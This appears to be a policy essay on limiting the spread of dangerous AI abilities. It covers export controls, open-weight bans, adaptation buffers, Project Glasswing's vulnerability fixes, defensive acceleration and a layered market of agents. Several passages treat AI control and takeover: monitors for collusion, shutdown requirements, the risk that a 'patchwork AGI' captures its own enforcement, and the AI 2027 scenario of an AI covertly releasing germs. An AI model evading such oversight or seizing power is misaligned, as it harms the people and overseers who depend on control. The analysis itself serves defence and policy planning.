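Before its release, a frontier model resembles a nuclear weapon in that only a few rich organisations can make one, and they need equipment that governments can count. After release, it resembles PGP, the encryption software that spread abroad despite US export controls. The nuclear comparison is especially misleading about theft, because stolen model weights are a finished product, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium.

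Restrictions on AI might also face the same legal challenge as restrictions on cryptography. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein persuaded US judges that the First Amendment protected encryption code as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech too, but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. The case for weights is weaker in one respect, because people can read code and learn from it but can hardly do so with billions of numbers.

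### Export controls in 2026

Export controls can't recall published weights, but Khawam argues that they can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one, but until recently a Chinese company could get around the limits on buying them by renting them in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this gap. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires exporters to have a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

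The rule also extends the licensing requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau considers likely smuggling routes. Companies with American headquarters can avoid the requirement if they meet reporting rules. The rule also narrows the ways chip factories can show that a foreign customer's designs fall outside the controls, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

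These controls are meant to hold back China, not to keep AI from terrorists. They could still do some of the latter, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models and would have less to publish if they had fewer chips. But some chips got past the earlier controls. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, suggested that Moonshot had evaded the controls to build its products, and that the Commerce Department is investigating.

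Direct controls on weights have been more limited. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered the weights of certain closed models but not published weights. The government never enforced it, and the November rule formally repeals it. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 could work only because Anthropic still had the weights on its own computers.

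On 16 October 2026, China published its own proposed controls, a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of exports that are banned or need permission. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government functions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one of the commerce ministry's stated aims was to prevent misuse, including by AI that writes malicious software on its own.

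The draft is lenient toward open models. It exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. It also exempts foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps, whereas the American order in June cut off foreigners' use of a hosted service.

While the rules are in draft, exporters must register certain transfers. Only six days after the announcement, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The system has so far delayed open releases very little, but it matters because it gives Beijing a chance to stop a release beforehand, which no other government can do to the companies that publish the strongest open models. It is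 unknown whether Beijing would use this power to stop a model because it was dangerous, rather than because it was valuable.

### The American debate about a ban

US officials have considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes earlier proposals, one of which would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked these proposals. The idea returned in July 2026, after some of those officials had left and Chinese models had improved. According to New York Times reporting summarised by The Decoder, the options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the models' developers, but the administration backed off for the time being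 after protests from Silicon Valley.

Supporters of restrictions are worried about different problems. In a July letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Cotton's office warned of dependence on China, citing an estimate that nearly 80 per cent of US start-ups build on Chinese models. The office was especially worried that defence contractors write software with a tool from Cursor, whose coding agent is based on Kimi. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more concerned with copying. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), he threatens sanctions against Chinese firms that secretly distil American models on an industrial scale. PBS reports that a House committee unanimously backed a bill to identify and punish foreign actors who do this.

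A ban on American use would reduce dependence, and sanctions might deter some copying. Neither would do much to keep the models from criminals and terrorists, who can download them from a foreign website and won't obey a ban. Tom's Hardware notes that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. Law-abiding users would lose the most, including defenders such as Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 against the July breach. Restrictions on hosting would affect more wrongdoers, because many can't afford the hardware to run the largest models themselves. But this would work only if hosts in other countries followed the same rules.

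The companies involved have commercial reasons for their positions. Just Security reports that 179 AI companies, later joined by OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon, signed a letter against restricting Chinese open-weight models. Many American businesses use these models because they are cheap. Anthropic, which didn't sign, opposes a blanket ban on open weights but wants measures against distillation by companies in authoritarian states. Those measures would protect its own products. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

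Another article in Just Security argues that restricting American open models probably wouldn't slow China, and that governments, universities and start-ups that can't build their own models would turn to Chinese ones. This seems right as long as China keeps publishing its models, but the argument is about influence and doesn't show that the models are safe. A related article in Lawfare criticizes the idea that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead.

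Some proposals fall between a ban and no rules. A Tech Policy Press piece argues that banning open models is a terrible idea, but that their developers should have the same duty to reduce risks as everyone else. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also rejects a simple choice between open and closed. US policy currently imposes no such duty. The administration's review of new frontier models is voluntary, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models are exempt. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models.

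Exempting open models from review before release exempts the models that most need it for safety, because that review is the last chance to keep a dangerous open model from spreading. Reviewing only American models, even with open ones included, would still miss most of the strongest open models.

Agreements between developers have the same gap. On 30 November 2026, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. These limits would bind only the laboratories that agreed to them. Open-weight models are a few months behind the frontier, so a developer outside the agreement could reach a limit soon after the leaders stopped there, then go past it and publish the resulting model.

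### When restriction works, and for how long

Restriction is most likely to work when a dangerous ability requires something scarce, few organisations have the ability, and all of them are willing to withhold it. It must also start before publication, so developers have to recognise the danger in time. If any organisation publishes the ability, the restriction fails for everyone. An American rule that Chinese developers ignored would therefore work only until they caught up, and in hacking they have recently been four to seven months behind.

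Even if every leading developer held back, falling costs would limit how long restrictions could work. Chip controls can make computing more expensive for outsiders, but if training keeps getting cheaper, the savings soon offset the increase. If the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of f each year, controls that multiply that cost by m delay outsiders by log(m)/log(f) years.

| Yearly fall in cost | Delay if outsiders pay twice as much | Ten times as much | A hundred times as much |
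|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 4 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months | 1.1 years |

These delays last their full length only if nobody leaks the weights. With five developers and a 5 per cent yearly chance of a leak at each, a two-year delay would have a 60 per cent chance of lasting that long. The expected delay gets shorter with more developers and with each year that better methods spread.

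A delay of one or two years is worth having if defenders can use the time, as they can with software flaws, and if the restriction still lets them use the AI. A delay does much less against a weapon that can never be defended against. The restriction would then have to last indefinitely, which is possible only if the cost stops falling while small groups still can't afford it, or if the weapon needs an ingredient that stays as hard to get as plutonium.

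## Policy analyses of preparing to live with wide distribution

If restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a year or two, much depends on how defenders use that time. Some analysts therefore plan for a world in which nearly everyone eventually has the ability, and ask what society should have ready by then.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new germ, that some people would try, that society can't yet stop them reliably, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. She rejects only the conclusion that governments must therefore indefinitely prevent such AI from spreading.

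She reasons that policies can aim at two kinds of target. A frontier target covers the most capable models at any given time. Training them takes huge computing clusters, so there are few developers to watch. A fixed-capability target is a specific ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. The first model with that ability may be very expensive to train, but reproducing it gets cheaper every year, so the number of people to watch keeps growing.

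Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Enforcing even the real nuclear regime has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, among other things, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

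Toner instead proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Against hacking, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models' abilities into defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Against engineered germs, she suggests screening DNA orders, developing vaccines that work on many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment, and expanding disease monitoring. She isn't an expert in either field and offers these measures only as a sketch. Many of them don't involve AI, so the strategy doesn't depend on good AI beating bad AI.

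How much a buffer helps depends on how long the defence takes. Suppose the buffer is six months, which is close to recent lags in hacking ability. Patching a major online service takes two months, so the engineers finish four months early. Replacing old control equipment in power stations and waterworks takes three years. At a steady pace, only a sixth of the equipment has been replaced when the ability spreads, and the last vulnerable machine stays in use for another 30 months.

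In the table, a month in which half the equipment is vulnerable counts as half a month of full exposure. If the work takes D months and the buffer lasts B months, where B is less than D, the total exposure is (D − B)²/(2D) months.

| Defence | Time the work takes | Buffer | Months from spread to completion | Months of full exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a major service | 2 months | 6 months | 0 | 0 |
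| Replace old equipment | 36 months | 6 months | 30 | 12.5 |
| Same, with a longer buffer | 36 months | 12 months | 24 | 8 |
| Same, with faster work | 18 months | 6 months | 12 | 4 |

Doubling the buffer removes about a third of the exposure, while halving the time the work takes removes about two thirds. Operators can also reduce the damage by replacing the most important machines first and disconnecting others from the internet until they can be replaced.

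The buffers can also overlap. If a new dangerous ability appeared every six months and each needed its own three-year remedy, about five abilities would be in general circulation with unfinished remedies at any time (30 ÷ 6).

Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a specific ability, or researchers can forecast it earlier. A reliable warning a year before the ability reached the frontier would extend the six-month buffer to 18 months and cut the exposure in the equipment example to 4.5 months. That would reduce exposure nearly as much as doing the work twice as fast, but it requires governments to spend money on a threat that nobody has yet demonstrated.

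She suspects that many supporters of non-proliferation want only a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view, though Hendrycks and colleagues argue for something more permanent. She also admits that adaptation could fail. If several new threats arrived within a few years, amid economic and political turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". Someone could also invent a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would end a buffer without warning. She is less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI that tries to take over, because people have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

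### What defenders did with a head start

Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, is the nearest thing to a real test of an adaptation buffer. It began on 7 April 2026, less than five months before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

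Organisations that own their code used the time to fix many flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Business customers of a related Anthropic product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports a later statement by Anthropic that it had made more than 18,000 security fixes to its internal systems.

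Open-source software, which much of the internet relies on, has improved much more slowly. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

The gap has widened since. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by 2 November, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this against Anthropic's dashboard and found that projects had released fixes for 629 findings, not all of which the ledger marks as fixed. The count of 217 also leaves out whatever companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products. Both sources have a commercial interest in the subject, since VulnCheck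 sells vulnerability data and Cornelißen runs a small AI bug-finding service.

Even the higher figure is only 12 per cent of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to 680 projects. If maintainers kept fixing them at the average rate since April, the rest would take about four more years. But some of the reports don't describe real flaws. Anthropic sent nearly 5,000 without human review, at the projects' request. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and rated another six as low-severity.

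Too few people are available to review and fix software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. Unpaid volunteers do most of the security work on JavaScript software, according to Gascón's *Newsletter #017* (2026). OpenJS, the group that coordinates much of this work, paused for almost three weeks from 17 September so that its volunteers could rest, weeks after GLM-5.3 became public. No emergency came up, but the group published a record number of flaws that September. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes a plan to shift the company's support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

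Publishing a fix also gives attackers a clue about the flaw it repairs. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks, so projects must patch and release faster. Ament and colleagues' test showed that GLM-5.3 can already do this. A head start therefore has to give developers time to write a fix and users time to install it before attackers work out what it repairs.

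Different people are also increasingly finding the same flaws. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in Anthropic's ledger in early September and 1,670 in early November. Partly because of this, starting in January 2027 Anthropic will give software makers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws before it makes them public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) allows exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as software used in critical infrastructure. A shorter deadline pushes busy vendors to act, but it can't make a waterworks replace its equipment sooner.

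It is hard to tell how much harm Glasswing prevented. Attackers have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, and nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, as Blanco reports, citing Lambert. Defenders may have fixed the important flaws in time, but these facts are equally consistent with most of the flaws being useless to attackers, or with attackers needing more than a few weeks to get started.

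### Software that comes with proofs

A mathematical proof can rule out every software flaw of a given kind, however capable the attacker's AI is, whereas patching removes flaws one at a time. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). A separate program checks each step of a proof, so users don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. Such work used to be very slow, and verifying seL4, a secure operating-system core, took 20 person-years.

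This is a promising use of a head start because a correct proof still holds after the buffer ends, even if an attacker gets a better model. But it holds only for the property and conditions it covers. One of the new proofs, for example, shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, other kinds of error, the rest of the system, or an employee who gives away a password. And 123 libraries are a small part of the software people depend on.

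### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, makes a broader case for putting defence first. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is known for advocating "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people, preferably ones that don't give anybody power over others.

Buterin's main objection to *AI 2027* is that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. In the scenario's worst ending, the leading AI quietly infects most of humanity with a dozen engineered germs in mid-2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Yet the same world has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

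He estimates how much a combination of such defences could reduce the spread of an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, immediately telling infected people to stay at home might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission 18-fold. Someone with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold cut would lower that to about 0.8, and the outbreak would die out because each case would lead to less than one new case.

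The result depends on how widely people adopt the defences. If cleaner air cut transmission only twofold and early warnings only 1.5-fold, the total reduction would be 4.5-fold. A disease like early COVID-19, in which each person infected about three others, would still die out. Measles would keep spreading, with each case leading to about three more.

Buterin is similarly optimistic about software. He expects developers to eventually use AI to find nearly all serious bugs before releasing a program, making secure code normal wherever lives depend on software. He suggests countering extremely persuasive AI by giving people AIs that run on their own devices and act in their interests. These could flag manipulation much as a Taiwanese phone app already flags rumours and scams.

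Buterin's argument for defence depends on three conditions. The leading AI must not control every country's security forces, be able to hack everyone's defences at once, or control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He thinks defence is unrealistic mainly in worlds where one actor gets far ahead, so he wants AI to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power. He sums up this approach as "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". He still favours slowing down superintelligence, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

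The objection to *AI 2027* is a good one, because a scenario should assume the same rate of progress for attackers and defenders. But once defenders have a technology, it still has to be installed in a billion buildings. Owners, voters and regulators would all have to act before they saw an attack, while an attacker could act without anyone's permission.

The most serious reply is that some threats have no known defence, which Buterin partly concedes. His biological arguments don't cover mirror life or the mosquito-sized killer drones in *AI 2027*. He answers that neither could bring the sudden, clean victory the scenario describes, and that it is easier to see how to defend against them, but he doesn't explain how. Filters could catch mirror bacteria in office air, for example, but not in soil, crops or livestock. So Choussat's point about a single unstoppable weapon still stands.

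Buterin also relies on deterrence. An AI that already holds a powerful position might not attack if the attack had a good chance of even partly failing. Deterrence works less well against attackers with little to lose, so his argument supports having several strong defenders more than it supports giving everybody the most dangerous abilities.

### Rules for a market of agents

Filters and patches protect people from attacks, but they don't prevent large numbers of AI agents from causing harm through ordinary business. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a system of rules for such agents. They think AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of many agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. To write a financial report, for instance, one agent could ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth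 to analyse trends, then combine the results. Such a network might become able to do nearly all intellectual work without anyone noticing.

Tomašev and colleagues would have agents trade with each other in a controlled market with four layers of protection.

- Market design: each agent has an identity that is tied to a legal owner and can't be forged, and automatic "circuit breakers" slow or stop trading when activity looks dangerous.
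- Baseline safety: an agent must show that it resists manipulation and that authorised people can shut it down before it may join.
- Monitoring: people and software watch for collusion and for groups of agents that suddenly become much more capable.
- Regulation: laws assign liability, and insurers charge more for riskier agents.

An agent would also leave a deposit before taking on high-stakes work and lose it for harmful behaviour. If an owner could gain $10,000 by cheating and overseers caught one cheat in five, the deposit would have to be more than $50,000 to make cheating unprofitable. No deposit would deter an owner who doesn't care about money.

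The layers protect best if they fail for different reasons. If each one independently missed a tenth of harmful acts, one in 10,000 would get past all four. If all four relied on the same AI model to detect harmful acts and that model had a blind spot, as many as one in ten could get through. Tomašev and colleagues explicitly assume that their layers fail for different reasons, and say that many of their measures don't yet exist in practice.

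It isn't clear who would enforce these rules in a world without central oversight. Somebody has to run the register of identities, confiscate deposits and decide when a circuit breaker should trip. Tomašev and colleagues admit that their framework needs "some degree of centralised enforcement infrastructure", and warn that powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself could capture it.

Private enforcement could replace part of this. Competing auditors and insurers could certify agents, and banks, cloud companies and customers could refuse to deal with uncertified ones. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, cheating stopped when every organisation checked a shared record for itself, which gives the idea some support. But it works only while uncertified agents lose a lot of business. If certification adds 10 per cent to an agent's costs and many customers don't ask for it, careless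 owners will undercut careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this problem and hope that certified agents could charge higher prices.

Agents could also stay outside the market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper on the same idea, points out that the default path leads to a market with no boundaries, in which AI agents simply take part in the human economy. Someone would have to build a separate market, and agents' owners would need a reason to join it. The framework could therefore do a lot for commerce between companies' agents, where owners want contracts and customers, but almost nothing about someone who uses a downloaded model at home to plan an attack and never sends an agent to any market.

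### Societal resilience

Some attacks will get past any defence, so society also has to be able to recover. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines resilience as the capacity to adapt, and presents adaptation as a crucial complement to policies that change what AI systems can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence today and want it to become central, with alignment as only one part of a wider set of protections.

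They give two reasons for this emphasis. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so society can't rely on non-proliferation or on every developer aligning its models. They also think that people and organisations, rather than AI's abilities, will set the pace of change. AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, for example, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask how testing could become faster and more efficient, instead of assuming that superintelligence will remove the obstacle or that the old procedure must stay.

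An example shows why recovery deserves attention. Suppose a hospital suffers one successful cyberattack every two years, and each disables its computers for 20 days. The hospital loses an average of ten days a year. Security that stops half of these attacks would reduce the average to five days. Tested backups that restore the computers in two days would reduce it to one day, and they help even against attack methods that nobody foresaw.

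The slow pace at which organisations adopt AI may also be less reassuring than Kapoor and colleagues suggest, because organisations are slow to adopt new defences too, while criminals can start using a new model at once. Kapoor and colleagues do say that institutions need serious reform. They also announce a new research organisation, STABL, to work on these questions, so they have an interest in calling the field neglected.

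Resilience also has a limit. Backups can restore computers after an attack, but people killed by an engineered pathogen can't be brought back, so most of the protection against such pathogens has to come from making attacks harder and catching outbreaks early.

### Planning for four worlds

All these plans rest on guesses about how fast abilities will spread and whether defence can keep up. A government that doesn't know the answers can plan for four scenarios and look for actions that make sense in more than one.

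Spread is best described as slow if the buffer is long enough to finish a defence, and fast if it isn't. With a six-month buffer, spread is slow for patching a major service but fast for replacing old equipment. Defence is ahead if finished defences keep the damage tolerable; otherwise offence is ahead. Both the speed of spread and the side that is ahead can differ by threat, so a country may face one scenario for hacking and another for engineered germs.

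| | Defence ahead | Offence ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Slow spread | Give defenders early access, pay for repairs, then let the models spread | Control scarce ingredients such as DNA and laboratory equipment, and use the delay to look for a defence |
| Fast spread | Install updates automatically, isolate old machines and train repair teams in advance | Delay the specific ability if possible, tighten controls on ingredients at once, and prepare shelters and emergency supplies |

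The bottom-right world is the most dangerous, and preparation may not be enough there. Governments would also be most tempted there to adopt the surveillance that Bostrom describes, though the surveillance would probably come too late if AI spread quickly.

Some measures are useful in all four worlds. Tested backups and rehearsed recovery plans limit the damage from most attacks that society can survive. Screening DNA orders makes some biological attacks harder whether or not a vaccine exists. Testing frontier models for dangerous abilities gives earlier warning. Disease monitoring also helps against natural outbreaks, so the money isn't wasted if an AI-assisted attack never comes.

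Such measures aren't always the best use of money. Suppose $1 billion spent on patching prevents 10 units of damage in the world with slow spread and strong defence, 4 in the world with fast spread and strong defence, and none in the other two. The same amount spent on recovery prevents 4 units in every world. If all four worlds are equally likely, patching prevents 3.5 units on average, so recovery is better. If the first world has a 40 per cent chance and the others 20 per cent each, patching prevents 4.8 units on average and is better. A fairly small change in beliefs can therefore change which option is better, so it is worth deciding in advance what evidence to look for.

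| Observation | What it suggests | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The lag in a dangerous skill falls below the time that defenders need | Spread is fast | Stop relying on the buffer and isolate what nobody can fix in time |
| Developers fix most serious flaws before a comparable open model appears | Defence is ahead in software | Expand early access and accept more open releases |
| The number of unfixed serious flaws grows with each new model | Offence is ahead in software, at least for now | Pay people to fix flaws and install the fixes, and delay the release of the best hacking models |
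| Novices with AI complete whole laboratory projects | Many more people could make a weapon | Tighten controls on DNA and equipment immediately |
| Filters, tests and broad vaccines stop new germs in realistic trials | Defence is catching up in biology | Install them widely and relax other restrictions |
| Somebody demonstrates a weapon that no defence can stop | Offence is ahead for that weapon | Move money from adapting to controlling its ingredients |

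Some of these observations need better data. Anthropic's ledger, for example, counts flaws of every severity and includes reports that maintainers may reject, so its growing total doesn't prove that the number of serious unfixed flaws is growing. It would be far more useful to count confirmed serious flaws and record when developers fixed each one and when most users had installed the fix.

Governments should also choose thresholds before the results come in, because AI companies, security firms and officials will each have reasons to interpret an ambiguous figure differently. For example, a government could commit to funding emergency repair teams whenever maintainers fix less than half of confirmed serious flaws within 30 days. It would need to recruit and train those teams beforehand, because a year of hiring after the threshold is crossed would outlast a six-month buffer.
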